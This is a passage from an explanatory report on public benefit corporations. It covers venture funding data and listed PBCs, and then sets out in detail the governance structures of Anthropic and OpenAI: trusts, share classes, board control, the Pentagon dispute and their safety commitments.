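Investors who expected the status to cost them money would likely have avoided PBCs or put less into them. To test this, Dorff and colleagues matched a list of PBCs from Delaware's Secretary of State to Pitchbook, a commercial database of private investments. They found 707 funding rounds in 295 PBCs between 2013 and 2019, totaling more than $2.5 billion. They left out Laureate Education, a university operator that had raised billions, because its size would have distorted the results.

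Most of the money invested in benefit corporations came from ordinary sources. Nine of the ten investors involved in the most funding were conventional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, while the tenth, Omidyar Network, also seeks social returns. Yearly investment rose from $139 million in 2014 to $871 million in 2019. Ten companies received more than half the total, and the insurer Lemonade alone raised $480 million.

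The paper then compared 345 of these rounds with 21,984 rounds in which the same investors backed other companies. The median round was $2 million for PBCs versus $2.9 million for the other companies, and the gap widened as companies grew.

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
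| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBC rounds remained smaller after adjusting for each company's age, industry and stage of funding, and for the year. Investors may limit their risk by putting less money into an untested legal form, and may accept more of that risk when the sums are small. Alternatively, founders who choose the status may run businesses that need less capital or aim to grow more slowly, in which case the status itself does not make their rounds smaller. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

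Two limits of the comparison make it harder to judge how much PBC status costs founders. It includes only investors that had backed at least one PBC, so it leaves out any firm that refuses to fund them, and the true disadvantage could be larger. It also reports the size of each round but not the share of the company sold. A founder who sells 10% of a company for $5 million gets a better deal than one who sells 25% for the same sum, but the two rounds look identical in the table.

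PBC status seems to have done little to hurt fundraising by start-ups that need a few million dollars. The later-stage gap would matter more to a company that needs very large sums, but the evidence for it comes from only 75 PBC rounds, and the largest round in the whole sample was $300 million.

Dorff and colleagues suggest several reasons why a profit-seeking investor might accept the status. Good start-ups are scarce, so investors may accept a legal form they would not have chosen, just as they accept a founder who insists on keeping control. Customers and employees may also favour a company with a public purpose, which would make the status profitable. Another possibility is purpose washing, in which a company is known for serving the public but behaves like any other business. Weak enforcement makes this easy, and investors who expect it have no reason to avoid the company.

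The pattern of investment fits either of the last two reasons. PBCs that sell to consumers raised an average of about $13.7 million, twice the $6.6 million average for other PBCs. Allbirds, which sells wool shoes and advertises its environmental goals, raised $78 million and reached a valuation of $1.4 billion. Its chief executive called the status a win for shareholders and the environment.

### How common the status is

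No one has a full count of benefit corporations. The Grunin Center at New York University's law school could verify public records in only 13 jurisdictions, which together list close to 7,000. Colorado has 3,057 and New York 2,170. Many of the listed companies exist just on paper, since only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026. Delaware, probably one of the states with the most benefit corporations, publishes no list, and the center found no comprehensive one for Nevada.

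In *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out*, the law professor Alicia Plerhoples counted 55 companies that took Delaware's version of the status in its first three months. The companies that later attracted venture money sold insurance, food, clothing, schooling and student loans, and one, Meow Wolf, makes art exhibitions. Stockholders of MPower, the student lender, brought the 2026 case.

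Large companies also use the status for subsidiaries. The food company Danone put its North American business into a PBC, and the clothing company Gap did the same with its Athleta brand. If the parent owns all the shares, it is the only stockholder that could sue over the balancing requirement.

Thousands of founders and managers, including some who sell yogurt or insurance, have taken the status for reasons such as conviction, marketing or recruitment, which don't require a view on whether technology might cause a catastrophe. The status is still unusual among start-ups with venture funding. The 707 rounds that Dorff and colleagues found are at most about 1.4% of the more than 50,000 venture investments made over roughly the same years.

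### Benefit corporations on the stock market

For about a decade, nearly all benefit corporations were private. ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism* attributes this partly to early adopters being small and partly to an assumption that stock market investors would shun them. Laureate was an early exception, and Lemonade and the food company Vital Farms were also publicly traded by 2020.

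In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) examined whether PBCs had used their charters to make up for the weakness of the default rules. He studied all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company. He matched each with 20 ordinary corporations of similar size, from the same state and with as many years on the market, and compared 359 charters in all.

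Some PBCs had added several provisions to protect their public purpose, some had added none, and most fell in between. Those whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to have added them. Dammann infers that some weak charters may reflect inexperienced lawyers rather than insincere founders, and advises legislators against tightening the law while practice is still developing. Without such provisions, a listed PBC is run much like any other listed company. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that the form requires a stated social purpose but otherwise leaves control with much the same people as in an ordinary corporation.

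### Etsy's refusal and Veeva's conversion

Converting was harder for companies that were already listed, because they needed the consent of shareholders who had bought into an ordinary corporation. Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, went public in 2015 with B Lab's certificate but without benefit status. B Lab required it to convert by December 2017 to stay certified. By then Etsy's business was struggling and activist shareholders had pressed it to change course. It gave up the certificate rather than convert, calling conversion a "complicated, and untested process for existing public companies".

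In February 2021, Veeva Systems, which sells cloud software to drug companies, became the first company on a major stock exchange to convert to a public benefit corporation. Delaware had already lowered the shareholder vote needed to convert, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Management argued that the status matched the company's existing values and would benefit shareholders in the long run by strengthening its standing with customers and employees.

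Veeva's charter names its public benefit as making the industries it serves more productive and creating high-quality jobs where it operates. A software company that pleases its customers and hires skilled staff does both anyway, so shareholders had little reason to expect the purpose to cost them much. Veeva was still a PBC in 2025, and its annual revenue had risen to about $2.7 billion, from about $1.5 billion in the year before it converted. The shareholder vote to convert shows that investors will accept the status at a profitable company whose public purpose fits its business, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a purpose that required giving up a major product.

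Shareholders outside management made the proposals that followed. According to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2022–23* (2025), the first proposals asking companies to become PBCs came in the 2021 and 2022 annual meeting seasons.

A listed PBC can change course without a vote. Dammann, summarizing his study for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warns that a PBC under pressure from investors can abandon its social goals in practice without amending its charter. Outsiders might learn of such a change only from the company's conduct.

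## Anthropic: a benefit corporation with a trust and founder control

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2021 and later added three layers of control. A trust elects most of the board, the seven co-founders hold a majority of general stockholder votes, and employees vote on a few matters. Delaware's default rules let a PBC's board choose almost freely between profit and safety, so Anthropic's choices depend largely on who picks its directors and who can change the rules for picking them.

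### The benefit clause

Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found this wording in filings that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from Delaware. In later charters, Anthropic changed this phrase to "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which it kept in the prospectus for its listing.

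The new wording makes caution a little easier to defend. Under the old word, "improvement", a board that held back a model for fear of an accident would have had to argue that avoiding harm counts as improving something, whereas avoiding a disaster is plainly a long-term benefit. But a board that wants to move fast can also cite long-term benefits, such as curing diseases that a risky model might help to cure in 20 years.

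Neither version mentions catastrophe, forbids any act or ranks safety above profit. Both make developing advanced AI part of the purpose, so directors who concluded that the technology was too dangerous to build at all might struggle to show that they were following the charter.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's public explanation of its structure, describes benefit status as "legal latitude" for the board to weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to deploy an AI system, alongside stockholders' interests. In its prospectus, Anthropic instead describes a duty, telling investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests in the statute. Both descriptions are accurate under Cook's ruling in the MPower case, since directors must balance those interests but courts will rarely question how they do it. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* also concedes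 that benefit status does not make directors accountable to the public or change their incentives.

The company also decides how to measure the benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Donations are easier to measure than restraint. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The fund could do a lot of good without making any model safer.

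### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to give trustees with no financial interest in the company real power to defend its public purpose. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents this stock as the company's main innovation on the basic PBC form. Class T stock carries no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. That number rose in stages as time passed and the company raised more money.

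The trust now elects four of the seven directors. In early October 2026 its choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred stock had elected.

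The empty seat mattered because it left the trust with three of the six directors. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would therefore have decided the outcome if the trust's three directors had voted against the other three. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the trust's four seats now needs an additional approval, which could make that seat slower to fill or give someone else a say in who takes it.

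The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. There are five positions, and four had occupants when the company filed its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
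- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Before appointing a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies that one holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She therefore learns of new trustees before they take office, although the existing trustees still choose them.

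The trust supplies some of the enforcement that the statute lacks. Stockholders who think the board has neglected the public must own enough shares to sue, find evidence and overcome the safe harbour. The trustees can replace the Class T directors without proving that anyone broke the law. They are also supposed to receive advance notice of some important decisions. loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model, for which the charter required such notice.

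Trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management, so the trust influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Those directors have the same legal duties as the rest of the board and must weigh profit too. Whether they restrain the company depends on whom the trustees choose and whether the trustees are willing to remove them.

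Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who favours stronger safety measures, sees little sign of that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support this description, since they have run charities, a think tank and a central bank, and none is known mainly for work on AI risk. They might not recognise a dangerous training decision in time. But because they have established reputations elsewhere and no shares to protect, they may find it easier to oppose management than AI researchers with friends at the company would.

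### What the earlier charters allowed

Anthropic's public account of the trust described "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would grow along with the trust's power. The account did not give the numbers, which Stein-Perlman considered the important omission because a trust that investors can easily dismiss has little independence.

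AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that amending the charter to modify the trust required a vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". A different threshold applied from November 2025, one year after the trust's final phase-in date. Stein-Perlman thought that finding these terms in the charter eased the worry about the trust only a little. A stockholder vote could still weaken the trust, and the public could not see all the agreements behind it.

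Another part of the charter seemed to give the trust almost complete protection. In the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman read it to mean that Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take power from the trust before then. Stein-Perlman said this reading "seems crazy". The charter also gave the trust five days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% trigger, since a company can change hands in smaller steps.

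In September 2026, Anthropic amended the charter again to prepare for its listing. In the amended charter, loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. If stockholders still had a way to dissolve the trust, loops concluded, it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had also not published a voting agreement that might have limited the trust's choice of directors.

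Other observers believed investors had such a power. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, and described a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors. That fits the company's account of failsafes. The trust was therefore well protected against an ordinary vote, but outsiders could not tell how well it was protected against a determined coalition of owners.

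### The founders' share and the employees' shares

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The October prospectus set out the resulting structure of five classes of common stock, only one of which investors in the public offering could buy.

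| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
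| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. That is enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any vote.

The founders' voting power is far larger than their stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. If the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, there are roughly 17 billion shares in all:

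7 × 240 million = 1.68 billion shares, or about 10% of the company

Each founder has promised to give away 80% of that stake. Once they have done so, the seven will own about 2% of Anthropic between them but still control a majority of the general vote. Having less to gain from profit will ease the pressure on them to chase it, but they would also bear little of the financial loss if they ran the company badly.

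The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportion as those of Class A. If Class A holders voted 60% to 40% for a proposal, for example, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass. When the founders are divided, then, ordinary stockholders would decide the outcome, which the structure otherwise prevents.

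Class F disappears once the number of founders in the holding company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. The Class A holders would then elect the three directors outside the trust's control. They could not replace all three at once, because the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The court let craigslist keep the same defence against eBay. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would become the strongest single power in the company after the founders had gone.

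Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4%, all of it in Class N. These shares carry no ordinary votes, so the two investors have none despite their combined 28% stake. Suppliers still have some influence through their contracts. Google, for example, has promised Anthropic a further $10 billion in financing on certain conditions, and Anthropic may listen to the firms that provide the computing power it needs.

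### Who can change the purpose, the trust or the status

Anthropic could remove its benefit clause, or stop being a PBC, by amending its charter. By default, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it. Anthropic's founders hold that majority themselves, whereas at an ordinary listed company the decision would be up to thousands of investors.

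Under the default rules, the board must propose a change to the purpose before stockholders can vote on it. The trust elects most of the board, so the trust's four directors can block a change by refusing to propose it. The founders can also block one, because the remaining 49.9% of votes cannot pass it without them. Together, the trust's directors and the founders can change the purpose without the support of any public stockholder.

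Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law also protects the trust's powers by giving a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would damage that class's special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so an amendment that took away its right to elect directors would need its consent.

| Change | Who must propose it | Whose votes the default rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the benefit clause | The board | A majority of general votes, which the founders hold |
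| Drop benefit status | The board | A majority of general votes, which the founders hold |
| Take away the trust's right to elect directors | The board | A majority of general votes, and the trust's own vote |

Anthropic's charter may add to these minimum requirements. The company created Class E to let employees vote on limited matters, and if those include the benefit clause, the founders and the trust's directors would also need the employees' agreement. A charter or trust agreement can also provide ways to bypass the trust's separate vote, as the old failsafes did.

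A merger could also strip the trust of its rights. Delaware courts have held that the separate class vote on amendments does not automatically apply when stockholders lose their rights in a merger, although a charter can extend the vote to cover that case. The board must still approve the merger, so the trust's best protection is to fill all four of its board seats with directors who share its aims.

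The default rules make the purpose much harder to remove than at a company where outside investors hold the votes. A hedge fund that bought 30% of the Class A shares could not force Anthropic to abandon the purpose. But the structure protects it only from outsiders. The founders and the directors chosen by the trustees could drop benefit status under the ordinary rules if they came to see it as an obstacle.

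### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The founders elect three of Anthropic's directors and the trust elects four, however the employees vote. The founders and employees also cannot reverse a board decision, such as a refusal to release a model, by voting against it. Mowshowitz is therefore wrong about ordinary votes when he reads the prospectus to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

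They could overrule the trust only through a special mechanism that changed its powers. This is legally possible because a charter may let named groups of stockholders vote to convert a class of stock into ordinary shares, or to remove its rights, without amending the charter. Anthropic's structure had failsafes of this general kind from the start. It would make sense to move them from investors to founders and employees when the company listed, because otherwise new stockholders with no attachment to the mission might have gained some power over the trust.

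The design of Class E also fits. Anthropic excludes the co-founders from it, so employees can give or withhold consent as a separate group. Popular AI describes the class as voting on "specified protections". Employees may hold a veto that stops the founders from weakening the trust on their own. The same rule would let the two groups weaken it together, over the trustees' objections. Which effect matters more depends on whether one is more worried about the founders or about the trustees.

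Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible as an account of a last resort, and Anthropic's earlier failsafes support it. The charter as amended in September, which loops examined, is some evidence against this reading, because that charter required the trust's consent before Class T could convert. But Anthropic replaced that charter when it listed.

If Mowshowitz is right, everyone who could remove the trust's power would have a financial interest in the company, while the trustees have none. Employees might still vote to defend the mission, especially if many joined because of it. But their support would be least reliable in a dispute where caution threatened the value of their shares, which is also when the mission would most need defending.

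### If the Class T share changes hands

Anthropic has planned for someone other than the trust to hold Class T one day, should that happen. The prospectus describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. Even if the new holder were not bound by the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

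If the trust's power to choose directors passed to a new holder, Anthropic would keep its benefit clause but lose the body meant to enforce it. The trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and they choose directors with that purpose in mind. A new holder without that obligation could choose four directors who cared mainly about profit. Those directors would still have to balance the three interests, but they could give the public very little weight, and the safe harbour would probably protect them.

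### The Pentagon dispute

Two decisions in early 2026 tested what benefit corporation status does when safety is expensive. In one, Anthropic kept a restriction that a powerful customer wanted removed.

In 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that AI could combine scattered personal data to enable surveillance on a scale that existing law had not anticipated. When Anthropic refused to drop its demands, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages other military contractors from using its products.

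Defense officials replied that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government, but neither they nor Congress chose Anthropic's directors or trustees. Anthropic answered that a company may decide what it is willing to sell, and that its two exceptions were narrow.

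Anthropic sued, and on August 27, 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

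Benefit status protected the directors against their own stockholders. If an investor had sued over the lost business, the directors could have admitted putting the safety of people outside the company ahead of profit. The status did not protect Anthropic against the government, because it concerns only what directors owe to the company and its stockholders.

The directors of an ordinary corporation could probably have refused as well. Under the business judgment rule, they could have argued that a malfunctioning weapon would ruin the company's reputation, or that many engineers would resign. It is also hard to show that stockholders lost anything overall, because investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June and at about $1.5 trillion in November, while the dispute was still in the courts. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders would risk a large customer for a principle, but not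 that they needed benefit status to do so.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy revision

In February 2026, the month the dispute came to a head, Anthropic loosened one of its best-known safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models. The original version committed Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures had not kept up with a model's abilities. The new version dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic instead offered published safety goals and regular risk reports, and it separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

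Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while rivals raced ahead. On this view, if the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones will lead AI development, which could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had expected in 2023, and that no single company could put some of the strongest protections in place. It has since taken the same position on slowing AI development more generally. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will limit its pace only if the rest of the industry does too.

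Critics pointed out that the original promise was supposed to withstand competitive pressure. Anthropic's founders knew in 2023 that it would have rivals. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried before the listing, Sarah Kreps asked whether competition from Chinese open models would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

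The charter posed no real legal obstacle to the revision. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a company policy, not part of the charter, so the board could change it without a stockholder vote. The policy's own rules called for the board to consult the trust about changes, but did not require the trust's consent.

The balancing requirement still applied, and a stockholder could in theory have argued that the board had neglected the public. Because Anthropic was then private, the plaintiffs would have needed to hold 2% of its shares, and they would have had to overcome the safe harbour. The board could easily have answered that "responsible development" can mean keeping a careful company at the frontier as well as stopping when a model may be dangerous. Both are honest readings of the benefit clause, and a court would not choose between them.

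Only the trust could practically have resisted the change, because it could have removed directors who supported it. According to Zinner, the trust had gained the right to elect four directors only that same February. Trustees who accepted Kaplan's argument would have had no reason to remove anyone, and a trustee who rejected it would have had to persuade the others to dismiss directors over a policy the founders supported.

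Anthropic could have made the promise much harder to withdraw by writing it into its charter. Removing a clause that required a pause under stated conditions would have taken a formal amendment, and the company could have made that amendment require a supermajority or the trust's consent. There are sensible reasons to keep technical thresholds out of a charter, because they go out of date and an error could needlessly stop the company. But by leaving the commitment in a policy, Anthropic kept the power to decide later whether honouring it was worthwhile.

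## OpenAI: a benefit corporation with conditions set by two attorneys general

Anthropic made its promise to pause in a company policy and later withdrew the promise. OpenAI has a safety rule in its charter because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on one before they would let the company restructure. The rule requires the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) to consider only the company's mission, not profit, when they deal with safety and security. Delaware's default rules would have let them weigh the mission against profit. But OpenAI's previous structure had put the mission first in every decision, so the company loosened the limits on its decisions when it became a PBC.

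### A stricter starting point

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that founded the enterprise, has no stockholders. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* stresses that the articles also bar the nonprofit from advancing "the private gain of any person".

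From 2019 the nonprofit ran its business through a limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC can write most of its rules themselves, in a contract called an operating agreement. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that OpenAI's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else, including investors' returns.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes two more limits in the old structure. Investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit had a right to all profits above the cap. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it.

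In practice, the nonprofit's control was weaker than these terms suggest. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. The consumer group Public Citizen told the attorneys general that since then the nonprofit had been little more than a "rubber stamp" for the business. It wanted the nonprofit dissolved and the value of its assets put to charitable use. If Public Citizen was right, the restructuring mostly gave up rights that nobody was using. But a later board might have used them, or an attorney general might have sued to make the board do so.

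Attorneys general have this power because OpenAI began as a charity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either could have challenged the restructuring in court, which gave them a strong negotiating position.

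### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 settlement

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a PBC would have run the business, and a separate nonprofit would have paid for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority stockholder. The attorneys general would have lost most of their authority over the business, because they supervise charities, not PBCs.

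After talks with Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days later, OpenAI (2025) argued that this arrangement would tie the money available for charity to the PBC's revenue and profits. Not For Private Gain objected that the PBC's directors would still only have to balance the mission against other interests, unless the charter changed the default rule.

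The attorneys general obtained that change. California Attorney General Bonta's office and the nonprofit agreed to a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, on October 27. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly identical terms the next day. Delaware approved OpenAI Group PBC's charter that morning, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

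The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

| | LLC, 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | PBC since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority stockholder's powers | Appoints all directors and can block decisions on safety |
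| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant is a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a total company value of about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's directors do not keep the money themselves, but they may want it for the Foundation's charitable work.

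### The safety-only clause

The PBC's charter names the nonprofit's mission as its public benefit. The MOU requires the two missions to be identical.

The charter also contains the safety-only clause. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or any other interest. The PBC statute does not impose this rule.

The imagined model is expected to earn $5 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Directors of a default PBC could count the $5 billion as a reason to release it, but the clause bars OpenAI's directors from doing so. They could still approve the release if they believed that the model would cure diseases, or that a less careful company was about to release something worse, because both arguments concern humanity's benefit.

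The clause's effect also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The MOU includes every decision by the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, but does not otherwise define the phrase. Not For Private Gain criticized the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying. Campaigning against a safety law has large effects on safety, but a company's directors might treat it as ordinary business, to which the default balancing requirement applies.

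The Foundation can enforce the clause as a stockholder. Delaware requires stockholders who sue over balancing to hold at least 2% of the shares, which were worth $10 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft easily exceeded that minimum, but it is unclear whether it applies to this clause. A stockholder could argue that directors who considered profit in a safety decision had broken a charter rule against balancing, rather than balanced badly, so neither the 2% minimum nor the statutory safe harbour applied.

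An investor could also challenge the clause itself, because section 365(a) provides that a PBC's board "shall" balance three interests. The MOU describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter change the ordinary rules on how a board manages a company. Cook had no reason to consider such a clause in the MPower case, so the question is open.

Removing the clause would take an ordinary charter amendment. The Foundation would also have to agree in writing, because it can veto any change to Article III of the charter, which contains the clause.

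### The Foundation's Class N stock

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a class of shares called Class N, and it can remove them at any time. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock, or to change its governance guidelines. It needs the same approval to give other shares a vote in electing directors, with an exception for some acquisitions.

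Other stockholders have a limited power to dismiss directors. Under the charter, as Not For Private Gain explains, a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a director, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors 47%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, and the rule means two-thirds of all shares, the other holders would need near unanimity:

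66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90% of the shares that the Foundation does not own

Microsoft could prevent the removal by siding with the Foundation, since the remaining 47% would fall well short of the votes needed. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But the Foundation's power to block a removal weakens as the company issues new shares. If its stake fell to 15%, removal would need support from about 78% of the other shares. A director who expects a delayed model to anger investors might give in before anyone calls a vote.

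The Foundation keeps these rights only while it holds the Class N stock, and the MOU lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up that stock. The directors would have to justify doing so as good for the mission, and the attorneys general could challenge them if they failed to.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks before release, or stop the release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power and must act through the directors they choose.

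The committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

If the PBC ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue it for breach of contract. The two could also agree to change the contract, but the Foundation must notify California's attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public, so outsiders know that the committee can halt a release but not how far its authority extends over training and testing.

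### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The MOU gives the attorney general no veto, but 21 days is long enough for the attorney general to ask a judge to intervene.

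The notice rule does not clearly cover an amendment that deletes the safety-only clause without changing the mission. Such an amendment would still conflict with the MOU, which lists the clause among its terms and ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge would have to decide on a remedy because the MOU sets no fine for a breach.

Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's default rules require a report to stockholders only every two years.

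The attorneys general can enforce the MOU and the Delaware statement, and can also act under charity law. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and the public. An attorney general could sue them for keeping PBC directors who undermine the mission, or for allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Members of the public cannot bring these claims, so this protection depends on elected officials who may have other priorities.

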